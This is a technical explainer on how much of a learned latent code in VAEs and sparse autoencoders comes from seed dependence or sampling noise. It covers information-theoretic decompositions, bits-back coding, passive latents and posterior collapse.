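# Latent variables that carry information the data do not determine

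## What a latent variable is and two ways it can exceed the data

A latent variable is a quantity in a model that nobody observes directly. For example, a statistician who models exam results may give each pupil a number for ability, although the dataset contains only marks. Neural networks use latent variables on a much larger scale and learn them from examples. A network turns an image or a sentence into a list of numbers, which researchers treat as a summary of the input's contents.

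A latent variable is part of a learned summary of an input. The summary leaves out much of the input, but it can also contain information that neither the input nor the training data determine, because part of it may come from a random number generator. This randomness has two main sources. Some networks draw new random numbers every time they process an input. Others process a given input identically every time, but random choices at the start of training shaped what they learned, so training again on the same data with different random choices would have produced different latents. Anyone who interprets a latent as a fact about the data or about a language model needs to know how much of it came from chance.

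### Encoders, decoders and codes

Kingma and Welling (2019), in *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders*, use "latent variable" in its statistical sense, to mean a variable that is part of the model but not in the dataset. Others now use the term more loosely. *Generative modelling in latent space*, a blog post about image, sound and video generators, points out that the latents of many current systems are deterministic functions of the input, and so not random variables. In this looser sense, a latent is any single coordinate of a learned representation.

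An encoder is a network that computes latents from an input. It might turn a photograph of a face into a hundred numbers, which together are the photograph's code. A decoder turns the code back into a picture of a face. An autoencoder is an encoder and a decoder trained together so that the output resembles the input. The prior is the distribution of a latent before anyone has seen the input. Across all faces, a latent for smiling might follow a bell curve around 0. The posterior is the latent's distribution after the input is seen, which for a photograph of a broad grin might be a narrow curve around 2.

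The variational autoencoder, or VAE, has a posterior built into its encoder. In the version that Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, introduced, the encoder takes an input x and computes a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each latent. The program then draws a random number ε from a standard bell curve and sets

z = μ + σε.

The decoder turns the code into a distribution over possible inputs. Training minimises the sum of two terms, which is the negative of the evidence lower bound. One is the reconstruction error, which is large when the decoder gives the original input a low probability. The other is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the posterior from the prior, which measures how far apart the two distributions are and is zero only when they coincide. With a standard bell curve as the prior, it equals ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²) for each latent. This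 grows without limit as σ approaches zero, so the KL term keeps the encoder from becoming a deterministic map, which, as *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) explains, would make the VAE an ordinary autoencoder. The amount of noise that remains depends on the weight of the KL term. According to *Generative modelling in latent space*, builders of image generators almost always scale this term down, usually by several orders of magnitude.

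A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a tool for interpreting another network. Its input is a vector h of activations, the numbers inside a language model at one point in a text. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, give the standard equations, which in slightly simpler notation are

z = f(Wh + b) and ĥ = Dz + c.

Here z is the code, ĥ is the reconstruction, and f is a function that sets most latents to zero; the TopK version keeps only the k largest. Training minimises the squared distance between h and ĥ, plus, in some versions, a penalty that keeps the code sparse. Each column of D is a direction in the space of activations, and together the columns form the dictionary. A feature is one latent together with its direction. In their main experiments, on the language model GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues use a dictionary of 16,384 directions,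 with 64 latents active at a time. The smallest GPT-2 has activations of only 768 numbers, so a dictionary of that size is heavily overcomplete, meaning that it has far more directions than the space has dimensions. Researchers hope that each feature will match something a person can recognise. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) describes one that responds to percent signs.

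### Sampling noise and seed dependence

The random draw ε in a VAE produces sampling noise, so encoding the same photograph twice with the same trained weights gives two different codes. An SAE has no such draw, so the same activations and weights always give the same code. But the weights depend on a seed, the number that starts the computer's random number generator. Differences between trained models that come only from these random choices are called seed dependence. A VAE can have both sampling noise and seed dependence.

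The meaning of *seed* varies between studies. Paulo and Belrose changed only the initial weights, and their SAEs saw the same data in the same order. Gerasimov and colleagues also held the order fixed. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024), the seed also determines which samples the SAE trains on, so two runs may differ because they used different data.

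The seed's effect cannot be divided into a share for each ingredient, because the shares do not add up to the total. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports the standard deviation of final loss among small language models, with five models per condition. It was 0.0076 when only the initial weights varied, 0.0072 when only the data order varied, and 0.0082 when both did. Five models are few for estimating a spread, but *The FID Lottery* (2026) found the same pattern in generative models, using FID, a score for how closely generated images resemble real ones. Varying only the noise used in training reproduced 77% of the full spread between runs, varying only the initial weights 67%, and varying only the data order 51%. Even when all of these are fixed, computers that split the work across several processors may add rounded numbers in a different order each time, which also affects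 training. It is therefore safer to define the seed as everything random about a training run.

*The FID Lottery* measured how much a quality score varied across repeated scorings of one trained model and, separately, across models trained from different seeds. The standard deviation was about 0.14 in the first case and 0.44 in the second. The same method can be used for codes, by repeating the draw with the weights fixed and then repeating the training.

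### Splitting the excess into bits

Information theory puts both kinds of excess on one scale. The entropy H(X) of a discrete variable is −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), the average uncertainty about its value in bits. A fair eight-sided die has an entropy of 3 bits. Conditional entropy H(X|Y) is the uncertainty about X that remains, on average, for someone who knows Y; whoever knows whether the die shows an odd or an even number still lacks 2 bits. Mutual information is the difference, I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), so odd-or-even carries 1 bit about the die. All of this also works with a third variable held in the background. In the form that *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) gives,

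I(X;Y|Z) = H(X|Z) − H(X|Y,Z).

Now hold the training data fixed. Let X be an input, S the seed in the broad sense, and Z the code, rounded to a finite grid. Put Z, S and X into the definition in place of X, Y and Z, and it becomes I(Z;S|X) = H(Z|X) − H(Z|X,S). Moving one term across gives

H(Z|X) = I(Z;S|X) + H(Z|X,S).

The left side, H(Z|X), is the total undetermined content, meaning all the uncertainty about the code that remains once the input is known. I(Z;S|X) is seed dependence, the part of that uncertainty that disappears once the training run that produced the encoder is also known. H(Z|X,S) is sampling noise, the part that remains even then. Sampling noise is zero for an SAE, so all the undetermined content in an SAE's code is seed dependence.

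The code's entropy is the sum of the information it carries about the input and the entropy that remains once the input is known: H(Z) = I(X;Z) + H(Z|X). *RAGEN-2* (2026) applies this identity to the reasoning text of AI agents, with the prompt as X, to separate how much the reasoning varies for a given prompt from how much it depends on the prompt.

Researchers who study the reliability of predictions have long used the seed-and-noise split, with a predicted label in place of the code. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a survey, traces the split to 1965. In that field, the mutual-information term is called "epistemic" uncertainty and the remainder "aleatoric". *A Mutual Information Lower Bound for Multimodal Regression Active Learning* (2026) is especially close to the latent-variable case because it has one random index for the model and another for fresh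 noise; the epistemic term is zero when all the models agree. The survey also describes how to estimate that term by training M models, pooling their output distributions, and subtracting the average entropy of the individual models' outputs from the entropy of the pool.

The same method works for codes, but M runs can reveal at most log₂ M bits of seed dependence per input, because that is the entropy of the choice among them. Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on one set of activations, so this method would give an estimate of at most 3.2 bits, whatever the true figure. They compared the learned directions instead, which avoids this limit.

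### Why the code needs rounding

The rounding of Z matters because entropy defined with an integral instead of a sum can be negative and depends on the units. For example, changing from metres to millimetres adds log₂ 1000, about 10 bits, to the entropy of a length. Rounding to a grid restores ordinary entropy, but each halving of the grid spacing adds roughly one bit per noisy latent, so a value of H(Z|X) means little without the spacing.

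Mutual information does not depend on units, because changing units adds the same offset to both entropies and the offset cancels when one is subtracted from the other. Adilova, Petzka and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric and Information Compression of Representations in Deep Learning*, recall that with a deterministic encoder, the mutual information between a continuous input and its code is infinite, because a real number has endless digits and the input fixes them all. Adding noise to the code makes it finite. For example, if the means of a latent follow a bell curve with standard deviation 1 and the encoder adds noise with standard deviation 0.1, the latent carries ½ log₂(1 + 1/0.01), or about 3.3 bits.

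Computers also impose a limit, since a 32-bit number can hold at most 32 bits. That limit is far too high to be useful for measuring seed dependence, because without coarser rounding, two training runs whose latents differ only in the sixth decimal place count as entirely different. The grid has to reflect how large a difference matters. The choice of grid also affects what one measures. Adilova and colleagues note that mutual information estimates from binned values actually capture how tightly the codes cluster. In their toy model, low mutual information can come from either tight clusters or strong noise.

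### One bit of data and one coin

Let X be one fair bit, and let the latent Z be the pair (X, C), where C is an independent coin flip. Then H(Z) is 2 bits, I(X;Z) is 1 bit, and H(Z|X) is 1 bit, so X determines only one of the latent's two bits.

These numbers do not depend on when the coin is flipped. If the encoder flips it afresh for every input, the extra bit is sampling noise, and anyone who encodes the same input several times will notice it. But if the seed determines one flip for X = 0 and another for X = 1 before training, and the encoder always looks up the stored result, the extra bit will be the same each time an input is encoded. It may even differ between the two inputs, as a real property would, and only a second training run with a different seed can reveal that it is arbitrary.

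A third case has no extra bit. The seed decides once whether the latent equals X or its opposite.

| What the latent contains | Total entropy | Information about X | Seed dependence | Sampling noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X and a coin flipped at every encoding | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| X and a coin from the seed's table | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| X or its opposite, as the seed decides | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

In the last row, the latent gives X exactly within any single run, even though the row shows no information about X and a full bit of seed dependence. The information about X is zero only because the calculation pools runs that use opposite labels, and anyone who knows which labels a run uses can still recover X.

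### Freedom that does no harm

Real representations have a lot of this freedom. The latents of an SAE, for example, have no particular order. As Paulo and Belrose describe, permuting the rows of the encoder matrix and the columns of the decoder to match gives an SAE that computes the same function with the same features, although its weights may look very different. A dictionary of 16,384 latents has 16,384! possible orders, and specifying one takes log₂(16,384!), or about 206,000 bits, none of them meaningful.

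A single code reveals only a small part of that, but enough to ruin a measurement. If SAEs have all learned the same dictionary, each in its own random order, and activate 64 latents per input, then every set of 64 positions is equally likely for a given input. Specifying the active set takes about 600 bits. The formula would count those bits as seed dependence, even though the SAEs differ only in the order of their latents.

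So any comparison has to remove the ordering first. Paulo and Belrose use the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing of features with the highest average cosine similarity (1 for two directions that coincide, 0 for two at right angles). Gerasimov and colleagues pair each feature with its nearest counterpart, even if several features share the same one, and report that the two methods yield nearly identical sets of matches. Scale is also arbitrary. In networks that use the common ReLU function, multiplying a latent by some factor and dividing its direction by the same factor leaves the output unchanged. The usual training recipe rules this out by giving every direction length 1. Even after these corrections, the runs differ substantially. In the largest model that Paulo and Belrose tested, only 30% of features had a counterpart in the other run.

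### What the input, the training set and unlimited data leave open

Saying that the data do not determine a latent variable can mean several things. One is that an input does not determine its own code. For example, a VAE produces a different code each time it encodes the same photograph, and anyone running the model can see this without retraining it.

The training set may also fail to determine the encoder. Suppose that in a small collection of portraits, the people who smile happen to be the same ones who wear glasses. One training run may learn a latent for smiles and another a latent for glasses, with equal success. A larger collection would include people who do only one of the two, and the two latents would no longer do equally well.

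Some choices about a latent stay open however much data of the same kind we collect. No number of portraits determines whether the latent should be high or low for a smile, or where it should come in the list. Those choices are harmless. It would matter more if smiles and glasses went together throughout the population, because more portraits from that population would never separate them. A different kind of data might, such as portraits of the same people without their glasses. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) similarly distinguishes uncertainty in predictions that more of the same data removes from uncertainty that only a richer source of data can remove. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable when the distribution of the data determines it. For latents, they add "up to stated harmless changes", such as changes in their order. *Everything, Everywhere, All at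 Once* (2025) applies the idea to explanations of how a network works, where a method is not identifiable if its standards accept two incompatible explanations.

The term I(Z;S|X) does not separate these cases, because it describes a single training set. One could repeat the measurement with larger and larger training sets, and any part of the term that disappears was due to a shortage of data. The part that remains is harder to interpret. Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement between their SAEs to a loss function with many local optima, where training stops because no small change improves the solution. If they are right, separate runs might never reach the best dictionary, even if the data determine which one it is.

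## Random noise in the codes of a variational autoencoder

Sampling noise is easier to study than seed dependence because anyone with a trained VAE can produce more of it by encoding the same input again. In simple cases, a formula also gives the size of the noise.

### One encoding, step by step

Suppose a VAE for portraits has a latent that tracks how broadly the person smiles. For a photograph of a grin, the encoder outputs a mean μ of 1.8 and a standard deviation σ of 0.3. If the random draw ε is 0.5, the latent is z = 1.8 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 1.95. The decoder turns this value and those of the other latents into a picture. If ε is −1 the next time the photograph is encoded, z is 1.5, and the smile in the picture may be slightly weaker.

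During training, the decoder receives only the sampled code z. Bonheme and Grzes (2021) point out in *Be More Active!* that people who use a trained VAE to summarise data generally take the mean μ instead of sampling. Each input therefore has a mean code that stays the same and a sampled code that changes with each draw.

### The evidence lower bound

A VAE should give the training data a high probability. Calculating the probability of an input x would mean averaging p(x|z), the probability that the decoder gives to x, over every possible code z. That is impractical when the decoder is a neural network, so training maximises the evidence lower bound, or ELBO, instead:

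ELBO(x) = E[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)).

Here q(z|x) is the distribution that the encoder outputs, p(z) is the prior, and E is an average over draws from q(z|x). The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second is the KL penalty. The name comes from the identity

log p(x) = ELBO(x) + KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z|x)),

where p(z|x) is the true posterior, the distribution that Bayes' rule gives for the code once x is known. A KL divergence is never negative, so the ELBO cannot exceed log p(x). It reaches log p(x) only when the encoder's distribution equals the true posterior. The true posterior usually has some width, because several similar codes could have produced the same picture. An encoder without noise would therefore be a worse match for it.

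Averaged over the data, the KL penalty splits into two parts:

average KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)) = I(X;Z) + KL(q(z) ‖ p(z)).

Here q(z) is the aggregate posterior, the distribution of sampled codes across the whole dataset. The split comes from writing the ratio q(z|x)/p(z) as q(z|x)/q(z) times q(z)/p(z), taking logarithms and averaging. The first part is the information that the code carries about the input, and the second is the gap between q(z) and the prior. Bonheme and Grzes describe how Kim and Mnih used this split in 2018 to argue that training should penalise only the gap, because penalising the information makes the generated images worse.

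A latent can have a large KL penalty without being informative about the input. If an encoder output μ = 2 and σ = 1 for every input, the penalty would be 2.9 bits each time, but the code would carry no information about the input because its distribution would never change.

### Why training leaves some noise

The KL penalty contains the term −ln σ, so once σ is well below 1, each halving of σ adds about one bit to the penalty. The noise also adds a reconstruction error roughly proportional to σ², so each halving removes less error than the one before. If the noise currently adds 4 units of error, the first halving removes 3 units, the second 0.75 and the third 0.19. Eventually another halving would increase the penalty by more than it reduces the error, and training settles near that point.

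Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018), in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, describe this as dividing a "total precision budget" among the latents. In their example, a decoder turns two latents, a and b, into the three numbers 4a + b, −3a + b and 5a − b. Noise in the latents then adds an average squared error of

50σₐ² + 3σ_b²,

where 50 is 4² + 3² + 5² and 3 is 1² + 1² + 1². If the total precision is fixed, meaning that the product of σₐ and σ_b cannot change, the error is smallest when σₐ²/σ_b² = 3/50. The noise in b then has about four times the standard deviation of the noise in a. So a latent's noise level depends on how strongly the decoder's output responds to it.

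### A model with one latent

In the simplest case, one can calculate everything by hand. Let z follow a standard bell curve, and let

x = wz + noise of variance s².

The weight w says how strongly the latent affects the data. The encoder's noise adds w²σ²/(2s²) to the reconstruction error and ½σ² − ln σ to the KL penalty. The sum is smallest when

σ² = s²/(w² + s²),

which is also the variance of the true posterior. Observing x narrows the distribution of z from variance 1 to this value, and the information gained is

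I(X;Z) = ½ log₂(1 + w²/s²).

With s = 1, three values of w give the following results. The last column is the correlation between two sampled codes of the same input.

| Weight w | Posterior variance | Information in bits | Correlation of two draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 1.66 | 0.9 |

At w = 0 the posterior equals the prior and the latent is pure noise, a state known as posterior collapse. At w = 3 the input accounts for nine tenths of the variance of the code, leaving a posterior variance of 0.1 for a single x. A larger training set would give better estimates of w and s but would not reduce this variance, because a noisy x does not determine z exactly.

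### Encoding the same input twice

The last column of the table is also a practical test. Two draws for the same input are m + e₁ and m + e₂, where m is the posterior mean and e₁ and e₂ are independent noise. They share only m, so their covariance across the dataset is the variance of m, which in the linear model is one minus the posterior variance. Each draw has a total variance of 1, so the covariance is also the correlation.

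Running the test on a trained VAE means encoding a few thousand inputs twice each with the weights fixed, then calculating the correlation between the two sets of codes separately for each latent. The test requires only sampled codes, so it works even when μ and σ are not available. The correlation ρ is the variance of the means divided by the total variance, which need not be exactly 1 in a real VAE.

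The correlation also limits how much information the latent can carry. Clapham, Bonheme and Grzes (2026), in *Unifying Latent Collapse Metrics*, prove that if σ is the same for every input,

I(X;Z) ≤ ½ log₂(1 + Var(μ)/σ²),

which is the same as −½ log₂(1 − ρ). The two sides are equal when the means follow a bell curve, as they do in the linear model. Otherwise the limit can be far too generous. Suppose that a latent's mean is +1 for half the inputs and −1 for the rest, with σ = 0.1. Two draws correlate at 0.99 and the formula allows 3.3 bits, but the latent can only distinguish two groups, so it carries 1 bit.

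A high correlation does not rule out seed dependence, because both draws use the same weights.

### Hiding a message in the random draw

Bits-back coding also measures sampling noise, by counting how many bits of an unrelated message the noise can encode. According to *Practical Lossless Compression with Latent Variables using Bits Back Coding* (2019), the idea began as a thought experiment, which Wallace published in 1990 and Hinton and van Camp in 1993.

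Suppose a sender and a receiver have the same trained VAE. The sender wants to transmit an image x and has a second file, which is already compressed and so looks like random bits. The sender chooses a code z for the image by using bits from this file in place of the random number generator. More probable codes correspond to shorter strings of bits, so choosing z uses up about −log₂ q(z|x) bits of the file. The sender then transmits z, which takes −log₂ p(z) bits, and x, which takes another −log₂ p(x|z) bits because the receiver already has z.

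The receiver decodes z and then x, and runs the encoder on x to obtain q(z|x). Knowing both this distribution and the z that the sender picked from it, the receiver can work out which bits of the second file led to that choice. Those bits have travelled free of charge. Subtracting them leaves an average cost for the image of

E[−log₂ p(x|z) − log₂ p(z) + log₂ q(z|x)],

which is the negative of the ELBO, in bits.

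In the linear model with w = 3 and s = 1, suppose we round both z and x to a grid with a spacing of 0.001. Transmitting z takes 12.01 bits on average, and 10.35 of these carry the hidden message. The other 1.66 bits are the information that z carries about x. Transmitting x then takes another 12.01 bits, so the net length is 1.66 + 12.01 = 13.67 bits, which is the entropy of x on this grid. When w = 0, all 12.01 bits of z carry the hidden message.

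For a given encoder and grid, the average length of the hidden message is the entropy of q(z|x) on the grid, which equals the sampling-noise term H(Z|X,S) from the previous section. A finer grid for z makes the hidden message longer, but sending z then takes the same number of extra bits, so the net number of bits hardly changes.

Bits-back coding has since become a working compression method. *Lossless Compression with Latent Variable Models* (2021) traces the first, primitive implementation to Frey and Hinton in 1996. It presents the modern version, BB-ANS, as the first to handle continuous latents. In *Bit-Swap*, Kingma, Abbeel and Ho (2019) adapted bits-back coding to models with several layers of latents.

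In practice, the encoder's distribution only approximates the true posterior, so the net code length exceeds −log₂ p(x) by the KL divergence between the two distributions. This is the same quantity that separates the ELBO from log p(x). *Improving Lossless Compression Rates via Monte Carlo Bits-Back Coding* (Ruan, Ullrich and colleagues, 2021) showed how to shrink this excess towards zero. The hidden message contains only sampling noise, though, so an inefficient encoder does not make the measurement of that noise wrong.

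### Active, passive and mixed latents

A VAE with many latents often uses only some of them, which Rolínek and colleagues call the polarised regime. Active latents have a σ² far below 1, like the latent in the linear model when w is large. Passive latents have a μ near 0 and a σ² near 1 for every input, and the decoder does not use them. This division appears early in training. In experiments on five datasets, a simplified KL penalty that assumes the division came within 3% of the real one during the first tenth of training and stayed there until the end.

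Bonheme and Grzes added a category of mixed latents, which are active for some inputs and passive for others. In a VAE for portraits, a latent for the tint of a person's glasses might behave this way. Its σ would be small for people with tinted glasses and close to 1 for people without glasses. The two-draw correlation for the whole dataset would then be an average that describes neither group, so it helps to check σ for each input.

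The usual way to count the latents in use is the active-units statistic, which Burda, Grosse and Salakhutdinov introduced in 2016. It counts a latent as active if the variance of its mean across the dataset exceeds 0.01. This threshold is arbitrary and fairly low. If σ is 1, the bound of Clapham and colleagues implies that a latent exactly at the threshold carries at most 0.007 bits.

Clapham and colleagues tested the rule on 180 autoencoders of four types, some of them without sampling noise. In the 96 with a clear division between used and unused latents, the rule disagreed with a more careful criterion on fewer than 1% of latents. These used and unused latents were so far apart that almost any threshold between them would have worked.

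### Whether to inspect the mean or the sample

The mean code and the sampled code are nearly the same for an active latent, because the noise is small, but they differ completely for a passive one. This difference has confused researchers. Locatello and colleagues found that latents were more correlated in mean codes than in sampled codes. This was a concern because researchers usually use sampled codes to check whether latents are separate, and then use the mean codes for other tasks.

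Bonheme and Grzes compared the mean and sampled codes of the 9,000 pretrained models that Locatello and colleagues had released. Most of the extra correlation in the mean codes came from passive latents, and without the passive and mixed latents, the two kinds of code had similar scores. Training pushes the means of passive latents close to zero but doesn't push them to be independent of the other latents. Correlation ignores scale, so even tiny variations in these means can correlate strongly with an active latent. In the sampled code, noise with a standard deviation of 1 hides these variations.

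These tiny variations can carry information about the input. In the photographs of toys that Clapham and colleagues used, a simple classifier identified the category of toy from the passive means with 37.3% accuracy, after the means were rescaled to a common size. With sampled codes, accuracy fell to 19.7%, about the level of chance. In VAEs whose encoders also receive the category as an input, it fell from 87.5% to 20.1%. The passive means in those models also helped to predict the camera's angle, which is independent of the category, so they contain more than a copy of the category input.

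Clapham and colleagues report that the average means of different categories were about 0.01 apart in a passive latent, while the noise had a standard deviation of about 1. Averaging around 10,000 draws for the same input would reduce the noise to that size. *On the Necessity and Effectiveness of Learning the Prior of Variational Auto-Encoder* (2019) averages 1,000 draws per input to count active units, which leaves noise with a standard deviation of about 0.03. That is low enough to tell an active latent from a passive one, but too high to detect differences of about 0.01.

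Which code to inspect therefore depends on the question. An analyst studying what the decoder can use should look at sampled codes, or at μ and σ together, because a pattern found in μ alone may be hidden from the decoder by noise. For a downstream task such as classification, mean codes are a good choice, and Bonheme and Grzes suggest removing the passive latents if the method is sensitive to correlated inputs. The choice of code may have little effect on accuracy. *Improving VAE-based Representation Learning* (2022) compared sampled codes, means combined with standard deviations, and the single most probable code, and reported accuracies within 1.5 percentage points of one another.

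Someone who publishes mean codes and wants to be sure that they do not reveal private information, such as a patient's diagnosis, also has to rescale and check the passive latents, because anyone who receives the codes can do the same.

The distinction probably matters less for the autoencoders in current image generators, because their KL penalty is so weak that it does little to keep noise in the codes. *Generative modelling in latent space* describes the "variational" in their name as largely historical and suggests "KL-regularised autoencoders" as a better name.

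### Adding noise to a sparse autoencoder

Some researchers have tried adding sampling noise to SAEs, which ordinarily have none. Baker and Li (2025) explain in *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* that noise limits how much information each latent can carry, and that fine distinctions between nearly identical features should disappear first. Adding noise might therefore push an SAE towards more general features.

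The test used a single-layer language model and an SAE that selects 256 of its 2,048 dictionary features for each token, or piece of text. The public implementation it started from does not sample. It fixes σ at 1 and passes μ directly to the selection step, so the KL penalty reduces to ½‖μ‖², an ordinary penalty on large activations.

With sampling on, the program adds noise to every latent and then keeps the 256 largest. Baker and Li ran the two-draw test on the selected features, encoding the same token twice with the same weights. At a moderate noise level, with σ starting at 0.22, the two passes shared only about 50 of their 256 features. Two random selections would share 32. Even at the lowest noise level the program allows, a σ of 0.05, the overlap was only about 116.

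The selection is so unstable because the activations near the cutoff are almost equal. In a trained SAE without noise, the median gap between the 256th and 257th largest activations was 0.0001, so even the smallest permitted noise is about 500 times as large. The noise also affects more than the borderline cases. In one model, 24% of the features selected in a noisy pass had a mean of exactly zero, so they were selected by chance alone and their activations reflect random noise rather than a property of the token.

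The main noisy version also reconstructed the activations less well, reproducing 33% of their variance compared with 90% for the SAE without noise. In an ordinary VAE, removing the KL penalty would let the noise shrink towards zero, but here it raised the figure only to 35% after the same 10,000 training steps.

A different selection rule, JumpReLU, made the choice of features much more stable. It gives each feature its own learned threshold and does not fix the number of active features. At noise levels where that number stayed near its target, two passes shared about 83% of their features. Reconstruction still fell from 92% of the variance without noise to between 68% and 79%, so noise must also do harm in ways other than causing the wrong features to be chosen.

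Baker and Li tested one small model with one dictionary size, and their results apply to noise added before the selection step. They suggest building the randomness into the selection itself so that training can account for it. They also cite VAEase, a 2025 hybrid of an SAE and a VAE that may already do better. Its developers report that it produces sparser codes than either an SAE or a VAE of the same capacity.

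## Posterior collapse, when latents keep no trace of the data

In the previous section's one-latent model, the latent was pure noise when the weight was zero. The passive latents of trained VAEs come close to this state, and sometimes every latent in a model does. The code then consists of random numbers, and the decoder's output distribution is the same whatever code it receives.

### Collapse and non-identifiability

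Wang, Blei and Cunningham (2023), in *Posterior Collapse and Latent Variable Non-identifiability*, define collapse for a given dataset x and given model parameters θ. The posterior collapses if

p(z|x; θ) = p(z),

so that seeing the data does not change the distribution of the latent. They call the latent non-identifiable if

p(x|z; θ) = p(x|z′; θ) for all values z and z′,

so that every value of the latent explains the data equally well. Their theorem is that the two conditions are equivalent, and the proof needs only Bayes' rule:

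p(z|x; θ) = p(z) · p(x|z; θ) / p(x; θ).

By Bayes' rule, the posterior p(z|x; θ) is the prior p(z) multiplied by the fraction p(x|z; θ)/p(x; θ). If the latent is non-identifiable, p(x|z; θ) is the same for every z, so it equals its average over the prior, which is p(x; θ). The fraction is therefore 1, and the posterior equals the prior. Conversely, if the posterior equals the prior, the fraction must be 1 for every z that the prior allows, so p(x|z; θ) does not vary across those z.

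Both conditions refer to one dataset and one parameter setting, so the same architecture can have a collapsed latent on one dataset and an informative latent on another. A latent can also collapse and recover during training as the parameters change.

### Two clusters and a label

Wang and colleagues' main example is a Gaussian-mixture VAE. The model draws a cluster label z, either 1 or 2 with equal probability, and then draws a point w from that cluster's bell curve. A neural network f turns w into a data point, with some noise added. The dataset has 5,000 points from two well-separated clusters, and f is flexible enough to produce any distribution.

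Two parameter settings fit these data equally well:

- Each bell curve generates one of the real clusters. A data point that is likely under one label is very unlikely under the other, so anyone who sees the point can recover its label.
- Both bell curves are the same standard one, and f bends it into the entire two-cluster distribution. Now p(x|z=1) and p(x|z=2) are equal, and Bayes' rule gives each label a probability of ½ for every data point.

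The likelihood depends only on the overall distribution, ½p(x|z=1) + ½p(x|z=2), which is correct in both settings. The label also has 1 bit of entropy in both, but the input determines the label in the first setting, while in the second the label is equally likely to be 1 or 2 whatever the input. More data from the same two clusters would not favour either setting, so the result of a training run may depend on the seed.

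A better method of computing the posterior would not help, because in the second setting ½ is the exact answer. Wang and colleagues also show this without a neural network, using probabilistic PCA, where the data are a linear function of the latents plus noise. They fit two latents to 500 points that really vary along only one direction. One of the best possible fits gives the first latent no weight, so its exact posterior equals the prior. In another test, they sampled from the posterior with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which uses no encoder. The posterior moved towards the prior as the noise in the data grew, and matched it when the noise had a standard deviation of 1.5.

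Another of Wang and colleagues' examples seems to be wrong as stated. It has a single latent α for the whole dataset, the share of points that come from the first of two overlapping clusters, centred on −0.5 and 0.5. They report that the posterior of α stays very close to the prior with 100,000 points. But if the centres are known, the average of the data should be 0.5 − α, and 100,000 points determine that average to within about 0.003. Every point adds weak evidence about α, whereas each of a VAE's latents is inferred from only one input.

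### Why training reaches a collapsed state

The theorem describes collapsed states but does not explain why training would reach one. One common explanation is that the decoder is too powerful. A text decoder usually predicts each word from the words before it, which is enough to represent any distribution over texts without a latent. The ELBO then favours collapse, because any mismatch between the encoder's distribution and the true posterior lowers it. When the latent has collapsed, the true posterior is the prior, which the encoder can match perfectly. An informative latent usually has a more complicated posterior that the encoder can only approximate, and the approximation error lowers the ELBO.

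Likelihood scores may be nearly the same for models whose decoders rely on the latents to very different degrees. Demisse (2026), in *λ-VAE*, compared two image models with powerful decoders. They scored 3.518 and 3.494 bits per dimension, but their decoders' sensitivity to the latents differed by a factor of 6.2.

He, Spokoyny and colleagues (2019), in *Lagging Inference Networks and Posterior Collapse in Variational Autoencoders*, attribute posterior collapse to the encoder. They trained a VAE with one latent on synthetic sequences. For each of 500 sequences, they tracked the encoder's posterior mean and the true posterior mean implied by the decoder. All of these means started near zero. The true means soon spread out, which shows that the decoder had begun to use the latent, but the encoder's means stayed near zero. Training then removed the mismatch by pulling the true posterior back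 to the prior.

To test this, He and colleagues updated the encoder until it stopped improving before each decoder update, and the model kept using the latent. This is good evidence because they changed neither the model nor the objective, so ordinary training had missed a better solution that was already available.

Collapse can also happen without an encoder or a powerful decoder. Lucas, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Blame the ELBO! A Linear VAE Perspective on Posterior Collapse*, studied the exact likelihood of probabilistic PCA. If the decoder's noise is fixed too high, solutions with collapsed latents are stable, and training cannot leave them by small steps. For a linear VAE, they proved that replacing the exact likelihood with the ELBO adds no local maxima, so the KL term does not cause the collapse there. If training also adjusts the noise level, the collapsed solutions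 become saddle points that training can escape.

Training can get stuck at a collapsed solution once the decoder is even slightly nonlinear. *The Usual Suspects?* (Dai, Wang and Wipf, 2019) gives an example with one latent and two data points, (1, 1) and (−1, −1). The decoder is linear except that it shrinks its outputs by a tiny amount and sets the smallest to zero. The best solution reconstructs both points perfectly, but the collapsed solution is also a local optimum. Near it, the decoder's weights are so small that almost every output is zero, and changing the weights slightly barely affects the reconstructions.

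Depth makes such traps more likely. Dai and colleagues trained ordinary autoencoders, which have no KL term, with 1 to 10 hidden layers on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. Training reconstruction error first fell with depth and then rose, even though a deeper network can represent everything a shallower one can. A VAE built from the same networks does even worse. Its best noise variance equals its average squared error, so poor reconstruction raises the noise level, which gives the KL term more relative weight. Dai and colleagues proved that a finite noise level is enough to make complete collapse the lower-loss solution.

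Demisse (2026) describes a feedback loop: as a latent's σ approaches 1, the noise hides the latent's content from the decoder, the reconstruction term restrains σ less, and σ rises further. *An Analysis of Posterior Collapse, Parameterization and Initialization* (2026) links collapse to poor starting values in deep Gaussian processes, a different family of layered models.

### The noise level at which a latent collapses

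In the one-latent model, suppose the data have variance λ and the decoder's noise variance is fixed at s². If s² is below λ, the best weight satisfies w² = λ − s², and the latent carries ½ log₂(λ/s²) bits. Otherwise, the best weight is zero and the latent carries no information about the data. For λ = 4, the latent carries 1 bit at s² = 1, half a bit at s² = 2, and nothing once s² reaches 4. With several latents, the same rule applies to each principal component of the data, with its eigenvalue (the variance along that component) in place of λ.

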